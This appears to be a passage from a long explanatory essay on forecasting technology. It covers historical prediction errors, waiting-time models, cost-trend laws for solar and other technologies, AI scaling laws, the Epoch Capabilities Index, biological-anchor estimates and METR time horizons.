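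The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the report mentioned that neutrons, discovered the year before, might also transform atoms. While crossing a London street, Szilard realised that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, creating a chain reaction. Rutherford had been right about the method he knew, but within a day Szilard had thought of one that did not depend on aiming particles accurately.

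Szilard did not know which element to use, and his early candidates, beryllium and indium, were both wrong. Enrico Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite before one sustained a chain reaction in December 1942. The American Nuclear Society writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, which makes the path look far too smooth.

Szilard had thought about chain reactions for longer than anyone alive, but his dates were no better than anyone else's. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on the chain reaction, to withdraw it. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. This was the first chemical evidence of fission, the process Szilard's chain reaction had been missing. In late January he cabled the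 Admiralty to ignore his letter.

Physicists' optimism also didn't track how close they were to useful nuclear energy. Badash and colleagues suggest that hopes peaked in 1932, after Cockcroft and Walton's experiment. By January 1936, Niels Bohr thought that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote useful energy seemed. Rutherford had become slightly more hopeful. That same month, he said slow neutrons opened new possibilities if anyone could find a way to produce them using little energy, which fission later provided.

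### The Wright brothers and Hilbert's three problems

Wilbur Wright's mistake is more famous than Szilard's, partly because he told the story himself. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, reprinted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901, two years before they flew, "that men would not fly for 50 years".

The number may not be exact. In a written account quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled predicting that people would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered "a thousand years". All three versions were recalled after the event, and they agree only that Wilbur was discouraged. In the written account, Wilbur was right about the broad outline, that people would eventually fly.

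Wilbur Wright was discouraged because the brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. They came to suspect the published figures they had been using, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes themselves. They used the results to design a much better glider for 1902. Even though Wilbur was working on the problem himself, he had mistaken an error they could correct in months for a barrier that might last for decades.

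Wilbur told his Paris audience that the shock had made him refrain from all prediction ever since. But in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January 1908, he still stood by a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909. Blériot had learned from the Wrights' work, so it is debatable whether he solved the problem independently. Still, Wilbur underestimated how fast his rivals were catching up, even though he knew more about flight than anyone else.

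In mathematics, the best-known case is a lecture that David Hilbert gave in Göttingen around 1920. Hilbert was one of the leading mathematicians of his generation. In 1900 he had opened a famous list of unsolved problems by asking, in words Conrad (2019) quotes in *The Hilbert Problems*, who would not be glad "to lift the veil behind which the future lies hidden". The number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended the later lecture, recalled that Hilbert ranked three problems by how soon mathematicians would solve them:

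| Problem | Hilbert's forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | In his own lifetime | 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Perhaps in the lifetime of the youngest listeners | 1994 |
| Whether 2^√2 is transcendental | Not in the lifetime of anyone present | 1930 |

(A number is transcendental if it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.)

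Mathematicians solved the problems in the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted. Rodion Kuzmin settled 2^√2, the problem Hilbert considered hardest, about ten years after the prediction. Platonic Realms' *Hilbert's Problems* dates the solution of the general version to 1934 and 1935, and Hilbert, who died in 1943, lived to see it. The Riemann hypothesis fell last, to the proof that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. Hilbert's reasoning was reasonable, because mathematicians had recently made progress on the Riemann hypothesis and had almost no way to approach 2^√2. But they couldn't tell from that progress how many steps remained.

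The story is weaker evidence about experts than it seems. Three problems can be ranked in only six ways, so random guessing would get the order exactly backwards one time in six. People also retell the story because it is surprising.

Hilbert believed that every mathematical problem could be solved, but even this broad forecast needs a qualification. The first problem on his 1900 list was the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Logicians later showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, so a well-posed problem may not have the kind of answer people expect.

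### How much waiting times vary

A forecast date can miss by decades even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a technology needs one discovery, and researchers always have about a 5% chance of making it in the coming year. The average wait is then 20 years. The chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/20), so the median wait is 14 years, with a 5% chance that the discovery comes within about one year and a 5% chance that it takes more than 60.

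A commenter on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compares waiting for a discovery to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player correctly expects to need 20 more rolls at the start, and is still correct to expect 20 more just before the roll that ends the game. In this model, the time already spent waiting doesn't indicate how close the discovery is.

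Now suppose the technology needs ten discoveries, one after another, each taking 2 years on average. The average total is still 20 years, but long and short waits partly cancel out, so the 90% range narrows to about 11 to 31 years. In general, dividing the same average wait into n equal steps divides the standard deviation by √n, so here it falls from 20 years to about 6. Forecasters can also track progress. After five discoveries, they should expect another 10 years, with a 90% range of about 4 to 18 years.

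This improvement depends on knowing that there are ten steps. Suppose instead that each discovery takes 2 years on average and has a one-in-ten chance of being the last one needed. The average number of steps is still ten, but the chance of finishing is now about 5% every year, because a discovery has about a 50% chance of arriving in a given year and a tenth of discoveries are the last. This is mathematically the same as waiting for a single discovery with that yearly chance.

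| What the technology needs | Average wait | Median wait | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | 20 years | 14 years | 1–60 years |
| Ten discoveries, number known | 20 years | 19 years | 11–31 years |
| Unknown number, ten on average | 20 years | 14 years | 1–60 years |

Forecasters who don't know the number of steps lose the whole benefit of there being many. In the last case, researchers who have just made five discoveries still have 20 years to go on average, so they can see real progress without learning anything about the date. Other assumptions about the number of steps would give a narrower range, particularly if forecasters could rule out very small and very large numbers.

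Forecasters may also not know how hard each discovery is. Suppose someone thinks the average wait is equally likely to be 10 years or 40, and so expects to wait 25. If 20 years pass without success, the harder case becomes much more likely and the expected further wait rises to about 35 years, which puts the expected date about 30 years later than the original forecast. I. J. Good's forecasts for ultraintelligent machines also moved later by more years than had passed between 1959 and 1970, though nobody knows whether he reasoned like this.

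In the model, discoveries come at a constant rate and independently of each other. In practice, a rush of money or better tools can speed up every step together, which makes the total time less predictable than the ten-step case suggests. If several teams work on a single missing discovery, the average wait is shorter, but the range of likely waits is just as wide relative to that average.

Under this model, Hilbert's error is fairly excusable. Even if the average waits for his problems had been 20, 50 and 100 years in the order he gave, and he had known this, he would have had only a 42% chance of getting the order right and about a 4% chance of getting it exactly backwards.

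### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, argued in his essay that people waiting for a clear sign that AGI was close before working on its safety would never get one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that evidence that AGI is near would be more like smoke, because people could always dispute what it meant.

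Yudkowsky's historical argument starts from Wilbur Wright and Fermi. He says that in 1939, three years before the first chain reaction, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, reports that Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. A 10% chance is far from impossible, and one 10% event that happens does not show that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

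Yudkowsky argues that progress depends on the people who know most, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. If Wright and Fermi could be wrong two or three years before their own breakthroughs, people outside the leading project have little chance of predicting one. Experts who say "fifty years" often mean that they do not see how to solve the problem. They feel the same way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

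Researchers tend to judge how hard future work will be by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier don't feel their own work getting easier, because they move on to harder problems as their tools improve.

To show how little thought lay behind confident long timelines, he describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result then was 50–60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%.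 Programs passed 80% in 2019, so the second forecast seems to have been correct, but by less than a year.

Events since 2017 mostly fit his prediction about alarms. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has now done all of these, but people still disagree about whether AGI is near. Many forecasters now say openly that it may be only a few years away, while others who can see the same results still expect it to take decades.

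An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky chose his cases because they were surprising. In a MetaFilter discussion with the same title as his essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", since it had been described as ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The broader record supports this reader, since the old forecasts in Mullins's study also tended to give dates that were too early.

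The waiting-time model strengthens the objection. If forecasters correctly gave average waits of 20 years for a hundred discoveries, about ten would arrive within two years. A writer could fill an essay with those ten, but they wouldn't show that any expert had reasoned badly. Correct dates can be selected in the same way. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, and physicists made it in early 1934, but one close match doesn't show that Wells had a reliable method for dating discoveries.

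Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, and claims only that such forecasts reveal little about the date. To test that claim, we would need to know how often experts said "far off" both when a breakthrough was distant and when it was close. His examples cover only breakthroughs that were close. The history of atomic power covers both periods, and optimists and pessimists argued in much the same terms from 1903 to 1938. That supports his claim for one technology. It justifies keeping some probability on the next few years, but not moving every distant date closer.

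Another reader, who expected AI to take longer than Yudkowsky did, replied that his point about secret or unpublished knowledge was not "probabilistic enough". Seeing no sign of a breakthrough is evidence, though weak, that none is near. Its strength depends on how openly the leading researchers publish.

There was also more warning of atomic power than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Once physicists knew of fission, in January 1939, they could name much of what remained to be done. On the night his team confirmed it at Columbia University, John Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Philip Morrison, then a student at Berkeley, remembered his own reaction as one word, "Bombs". This was almost four years before the first chain reaction and more than six before Hiroshima. But three days after Dunning's note, Washington's *Evening Star* said on its front page that the finding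 had "at present no significance" as a practical source of power.

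## Which technology trends can be extrapolated

A discovery is hard to date when it depends on one missing idea. But products usually get cheaper through many small improvements. Some come earlier than expected and others later, and these differences partly cancel out, so the cost of a product can fall steadily for decades even though nobody knows what the next improvement will be.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

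Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Researchers now use the name *Moore's law* for any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

If r is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves every seven years.

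*Wright's law* links cost to production instead of time. The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that each doubling of cumulative production, the total made so far, lowers the cost by the same percentage, according to Our World in Data. The cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper.

Under Moore's law, a government that wants cheap solar panels only has to wait. Under Wright's law, someone has to build panels before the cost falls, so the government can speed up the fall by buying them.

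It is hard to tell which rule is right, because they give the same forecast whenever production grows at a steady rate. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and r is 0.10. The cost then falls by 26% every three years, and so by 26% per doubling. If production began to double every two years, Wright's law would imply a fall of about 14% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 9.5%.

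### Testing the rules on the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting to test six forecasting rules. For each past year, they fitted the rules to the earlier data only and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

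Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A more complicated rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the study dropped it from the comparison. For the other rules, the study's error model implies that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

Wright's law had such a small advantage because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. Nagy and colleagues point out that distinguishing the two rules requires technologies with unsteady production, and they had none. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one rule predicts too high or too low a cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Agreement between the two rules is therefore not independent confirmation of a forecast.

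Nagy and colleagues also found that many technologies improve exponentially, and that computing differs mainly in its speed of improvement. This partly answers the worry that computing forecasts did well only because of one exceptional trend, since forecasters could also have extended slower trends in chemicals and energy.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a similar test to measure how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They started with 66 technologies, whose costs had changed at very different rates. Transistors had become about 39% cheaper each year, solar panels 10% and American milk 2%. They kept the 53 that had clearly improved and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of cost data.

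Dropping the other 13 technologies, which included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, made the test easier. Farmer and Lafond chose what to exclude by looking at the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Nuclear and solar power both had their first practical uses in the late 1950s. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. The method works for trends that have already lasted some years, so no one could have used it in 1958 to predict which of the two would become cheap.

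### How errors grow with the horizon

In the simplest model behind these tests, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus random noise with standard deviation K. A forecaster averages the changes over the past m years and extends that average τ years into the future.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New noise arrives every year, which adds K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated average is also slightly off, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is:

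error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.15, the forecaster has 20 years of data, and the natural logarithm of cost has fallen by 0.10 a year. These figures are close to those for solar panels. Over the next 20 years, the logarithm would be expected to fall by 2.0, which would bring the cost down to about 14% of today's. The variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20) = 0.9, so the standard error is about 0.95, or a factor of 2.6 in cost. Anything from 5% to 35% of today's cost would be unsurprising. But the chance that the cost doesn't fall at all is only about 2%, because the forecast would have to be too low by more than two standard errors.

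| Years ahead | Forecast cost, as a share of today's | Typical error | Chance that cost has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | factor of 1.2 | 74% |
| 5 | 61% | factor of 1.5 | 91% |
| 10 | 37% | factor of 1.8 | 96% |
| 20 | 14% | factor of 2.6 | 98% |

As a forecast looks further ahead, the level becomes less certain but the direction becomes more certain, because the trend adds the same amount every year while good and bad years partly cancel. The direction is reliable only if the trend is strong compared with the noise. Aluminium has become about 2% cheaper a year, but with noise (K) of 0.08, the same calculation gives only a 79% chance that it will be cheaper in 20 years.

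A short record also makes the forecast much worse. With five years of data instead of 20, the typical error for the solar example rises from a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, because the forecaster knows the average change less precisely.

Even these figures understate the uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond found that actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied, because an unusually good or bad year tended to affect the next one. Their adjusted formula allows for this. In the solar example, it raises the standard error to about 1.28, a factor of 3.6, and lowers the chance of a fall to 94%. They chose the strength of the link between years to match the errors they had observed, so the adjusted formula still needs to be tested on new data.

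### Experts, official forecasts and solar power

Forecasters can also ask experts what a technology will cost. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares earlier expert forecasts, and forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, with actual costs in 2019. The technologies were nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

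Models that extrapolate past costs did better than experts at forecasting the costs of six technologies. The models' ranges, meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods gave median costs that were too high for five of the six. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models are generally better, because the comparison covered few technologies, a horizon of ten years at most, and a period when climate policies were pushing down the costs of several technologies together. For a very new technology, there may be no cost data to extrapolate, and experts are then the only source.

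Even a good long-term average can mislead, as wind power shows. Onshore wind had become cheaper at a fairly steady rate per doubling of production. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that in the five years or so before 2020, the fall per doubling was two to four times the long-term average. Most of the experts the lab surveyed in 2015 did not expect this.

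A forecaster using Wright's law also has to decide what counts as production. *The structure of technological learning* found that different reasonable choices for electrolysers lead to substantially different forecasts, even when the assumed fall in cost per doubling of production is the same. Suppose 90 machines of an old design and 10 of a new one have been built, 90 more of the new design follow, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. If makers of the new design learn only from their own machines, production has risen tenfold and the cost falls by 52%. If they learn from all machines, production has not quite doubled and the cost falls by 19%.

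The best-known errors in official forecasts concern solar installations. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*. A study of the 1993 to 2022 editions, reported by pv magazine, found that their projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but their solar projections were much too low. In one edition's central scenario, the world would add 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable power a year through 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. In 2025 the world added more than 600 GW of solar power alone, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

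The IEA can answer that its scenarios work out the consequences of stated policies and are not predictions. That is a fair defence of any one edition, but a weaker one of thirty years of errors in the same direction, since anyone who relied on the scenarios would have planned for too little solar power each time. In the 2025 edition, pv magazine reports, solar additions average 540 GW a year through 2035, which is less than the world added in 2025. Growth could stall this time, because power grids are having trouble absorbing the new panels.

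Extending the trend in installations would have been wrong in the other direction. Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that growth continued. They called this only an extrapolation and warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. In 2024 all renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity, and electricity accounts for roughly 40% of energy use, so solar will almost certainly fall short of 20% by 2027. Panel costs can keep falling long after growth in solar's share of the world's energy has to slow.

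Some errors come simply from using outdated prices. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared its own cost forecasts with scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It found that 85% of the scenarios had solar costs above its median forecast, mainly because they started from old prices that had since fallen. For wind, the forecasts and scenarios agreed well.

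### How often trends jump

A technology can also leave its trend suddenly when people find a different way to do the same thing. AI Impacts studied such jumps to get a base rate for sudden progress in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends and lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate. Another five each brought between ten and a hundred years of progress.

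The largest jumps came from new physical principles. *Historic trends in technological progress* lists the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858 as worth 2,085 years of earlier progress in sending a short message across the ocean, because until then messages had gone by ship. Grace (2015) estimated that the first nuclear weapons were worth about 6,000 years. Someone extrapolating the speed of ships in 1857, or the power of explosives in 1938, would have seen no sign of these jumps in the data.

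The study probably makes jumps look more common than they are. AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for good examples of jumps, according to Discover Magazine, so the collection leans towards trends that have them. The trends also cover long periods. The speed of messages across the Atlantic made three jumps, each equal to over a thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but the record runs from 1493 to 1929.

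Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes slow trends more likely to show large ones. Ships were getting faster so gradually that any large gain in speed equalled centuries of earlier progress. For transistors, a century of progress at once would mean a fall in cost by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. A fast trend can therefore change abruptly in ways that matter a great deal without counting as a large jump in this study.

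### Training compute and scaling laws

AI developers have a rule that resembles Wright's law. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and developers measure its average error, called the loss. Across models of very different sizes, the loss falls smoothly as developers use more training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

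Here C is training compute, a and b are constants, and the floor is the loss that no amount of training removes. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining loss above the floor. Developers can use this relationship, called a *scaling law*, to estimate a large model's loss from several small models before paying to train the large one.

A scaling law contains no dates, so a forecaster who wants a date has to predict how much compute developers will use and how efficiently they will use it. Epoch AI estimates that, thanks to better software, developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. If a company also used four times as much compute each year, the combined effect would equal a 24-fold yearly increase in compute with unchanged software.

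Such growth depends on money, electricity and chips, which could run short. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. That supports extrapolating for a few years. But growth at these rates cannot last for many decades, for the same reason that solar power's share of energy cannot keep growing by 42.5% a year.

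### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers cannot tell from a model's loss alone how well it will write software or solve equations. Benchmarks measure these abilities more directly, but models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, and its scores stop rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, with an estimate of each one's difficulty. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

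Record scores rose by about 6 points a year from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in many steps before answering. The table compares the actual records with both trends, and extends Epoch AI's straight line for the older trend beyond its end in February 2025.

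| Date in 2026 | Record score | Trend since September 2024 (90% range) | Older trend, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 (158.9–166.9) | 144 |
| 27 August | 162.5 | 165.0 (161.7–170.5) | 145 |
| 12 November | 174 | 168.0 (164.5–174.1) | 146 |

A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the older trend would have been about 28 points too low by November 2026, an error equal to more than four years of progress at the old pace. It would have been based on only 18 months of data, and the formula for cost forecasts shows why extrapolating from so short a record is risky.

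The newer trend has done better, but short stretches have been misleading. No model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 between June and the end of August 2026, and progress seemed to be slowing. In November Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and at the very top of the 90% range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, so the high score is unlikely to be specific to one model. It is too early to tell whether the trend has steepened again.

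Even the size and date of the 2024 change are uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve and found that two straight lines fitted best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. These curves give similar forecasts for the next six months, the period Epoch AI used to compare them. Their forecasts over twenty years differ greatly, since one of the accelerating curves reaches infinity on a particular date.

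### Why an index does not predict particular tasks

The same analysis included three other measures of progress. METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests had also sped up, but WeirdML had not. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so a rising index is weak evidence about work that a computer cannot check.

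Even within mathematics, a smooth index can hide sudden changes in what models can do. Epoch AI's mathematics index assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the problem and a is how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Suppose a is 0.3. A model 10 points below the difficulty then has a 5% chance, and one 10 points above it has a 95% chance. At 14 points a year, the problem goes from almost impossible to almost certain in about 17 months, while the index rises in a straight line.

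To predict when that will happen, a forecaster needs to know b, but can estimate it only after some models have solved the problem and others have failed. As long as every model fails, the results show only that the problem is too hard for current models. Even a forecaster who knew in 2023 that the index would reach 174 in November 2026 could not have predicted that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis that month, because nobody knew where the problem fell on the scale.

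In 1988, Hans Moravec could not tell from the trend in supercomputer speed how fast a machine would need to be to match a person. Similarly, no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) marks human-level AI. The index's current trend line would reach about 354 at the start of 2040, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

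## How a sound trend can give a wrong date

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster also has to choose a threshold for it to cross, such as the computing power of a human brain or a task that would take a person a year. If the quantity grows exponentially, the wait is

years to go = D / g

where D is the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and g is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much computing power as developers have now, and computing power grows tenfold every two years. Then D is 6, g is 0.5 and the wait is 12 years.

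An error in the distance to the threshold shifts the forecast date by that error divided by the growth rate, g, however far away the threshold is. An error in the growth rate accumulates each year, so it shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

| Distance (D) | Forecast wait if g is 0.5 | Wait if D is really 1 larger | Wait if g is really 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
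| 6 | 12 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 12 | 24 years | 26 years | 30 years |

These errors come on top of the yearly noise in the trend itself.

When a trend grows slowly, uncertainty about the threshold it must reach leads to a wide range of possible dates. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how fast computing power will grow, but knows the amount required only to within ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, it gains about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and the earliest and latest possible dates are about 66 years apart. If it gains a full order of magnitude a year, they are only 10 years apart.

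### Estimates anchored on the brain

Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast used the computing power of the human brain as its threshold. He expected the price of a computer that could match it to fall from $10 million to $1,000 in about twenty years, or tenfold every five years. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. At Moravec's rate, that difference alone would delay the $1,000 computer from 2030 to the mid-2040s. Kurzweil still expected personal computers to reach his higher figure around 2020, because he thought computing would get cheaper much faster.

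The most detailed estimate of this kind is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She posted it in 2020 with a warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". By transformative AI she meant AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how many calculations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, whereas Moravec had asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain. She did not know which biological quantity was the best guide, so she used six and gave each a weight.

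| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The calculations a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
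| Evolution | The calculations of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Cotra estimated about 10⁴¹ for evolution, 17 orders of magnitude more.

She then estimated when someone could afford each training run. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the amount needed about every two to three. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Together, these trends expand the largest affordable training run by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after 2025. At that rate the lifetime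 and evolution anchors are more than 40 years apart, and the gap is even longer because growth slows once budgets reach the ceiling. If feedback takes a thousand times longer to arrive, training requires about a thousand times more computing, which delays the date by seven or eight years.

When Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she recalled that her model from two years earlier had given transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. She raised the chance to about 35% and moved the median to about 2040. She had changed her mind about the speed of progress, but the median moved largely because she had chosen an easier threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that developers could probably train it with quick feedback.

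In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the practice of forecasting AGI from the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use calculations so differently that the number a brain needs is almost no guide to the number a machine needs. He also argued that the machine's number depends on the training method, and that whoever builds AGI will probably use methods nobody had in 2020. Cotra had assumed that better methods would steadily reduce the requirement each year, while Yudkowsky expected occasional new ideas to change it abruptly. He added that Moravec's earlier attempt had failed, and that forecasters tend to put AGI thirty years away whatever the year, as Cotra's median did.

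Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still defended the method. He argued that if a very large training run would work even with today's methods, the year when somebody can afford it is a rough latest date, and better methods would only bring that date forward. This answers Yudkowsky's point about new methods well, but the bound is loose because all the anchors may be too low and those who can afford the training run may not pay for it. The bound is also of little use to someone choosing between 2030 and 2050.

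The forecast date also depends on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI's later estimate of software progress, combined with a fourfold yearly increase in computing, implies growth of about 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, more than three times the rate Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. At that rate, developers would cover all 17 orders of magnitude in about 12 years, though they are very unlikely to sustain it for that long.

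### METR's time horizons

Because nobody can measure how far AI is from a brain, many forecasters now use thresholds based on the work AI can do. The most influential is METR's time horizon. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and usually reports the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan found that the horizon of the best models was about 50 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

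Suppose the threshold is a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the trend reaches the threshold in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028; if each takes seven months, it gets there in about 43 months, in mid-2030.

Other estimates of the doubling time give other dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the doubling time was about 135 days during 2025, shorter than in earlier years. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced part of its task collection and found that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks.

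| Period covered | Doubling time | Months from 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 43 |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 28 |
| 2023 to January 2026, new tasks | 131 days | 27 |
| 2024 to January 2026, new tasks | 89 days | 18 |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 22 |

The change of tasks made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed.

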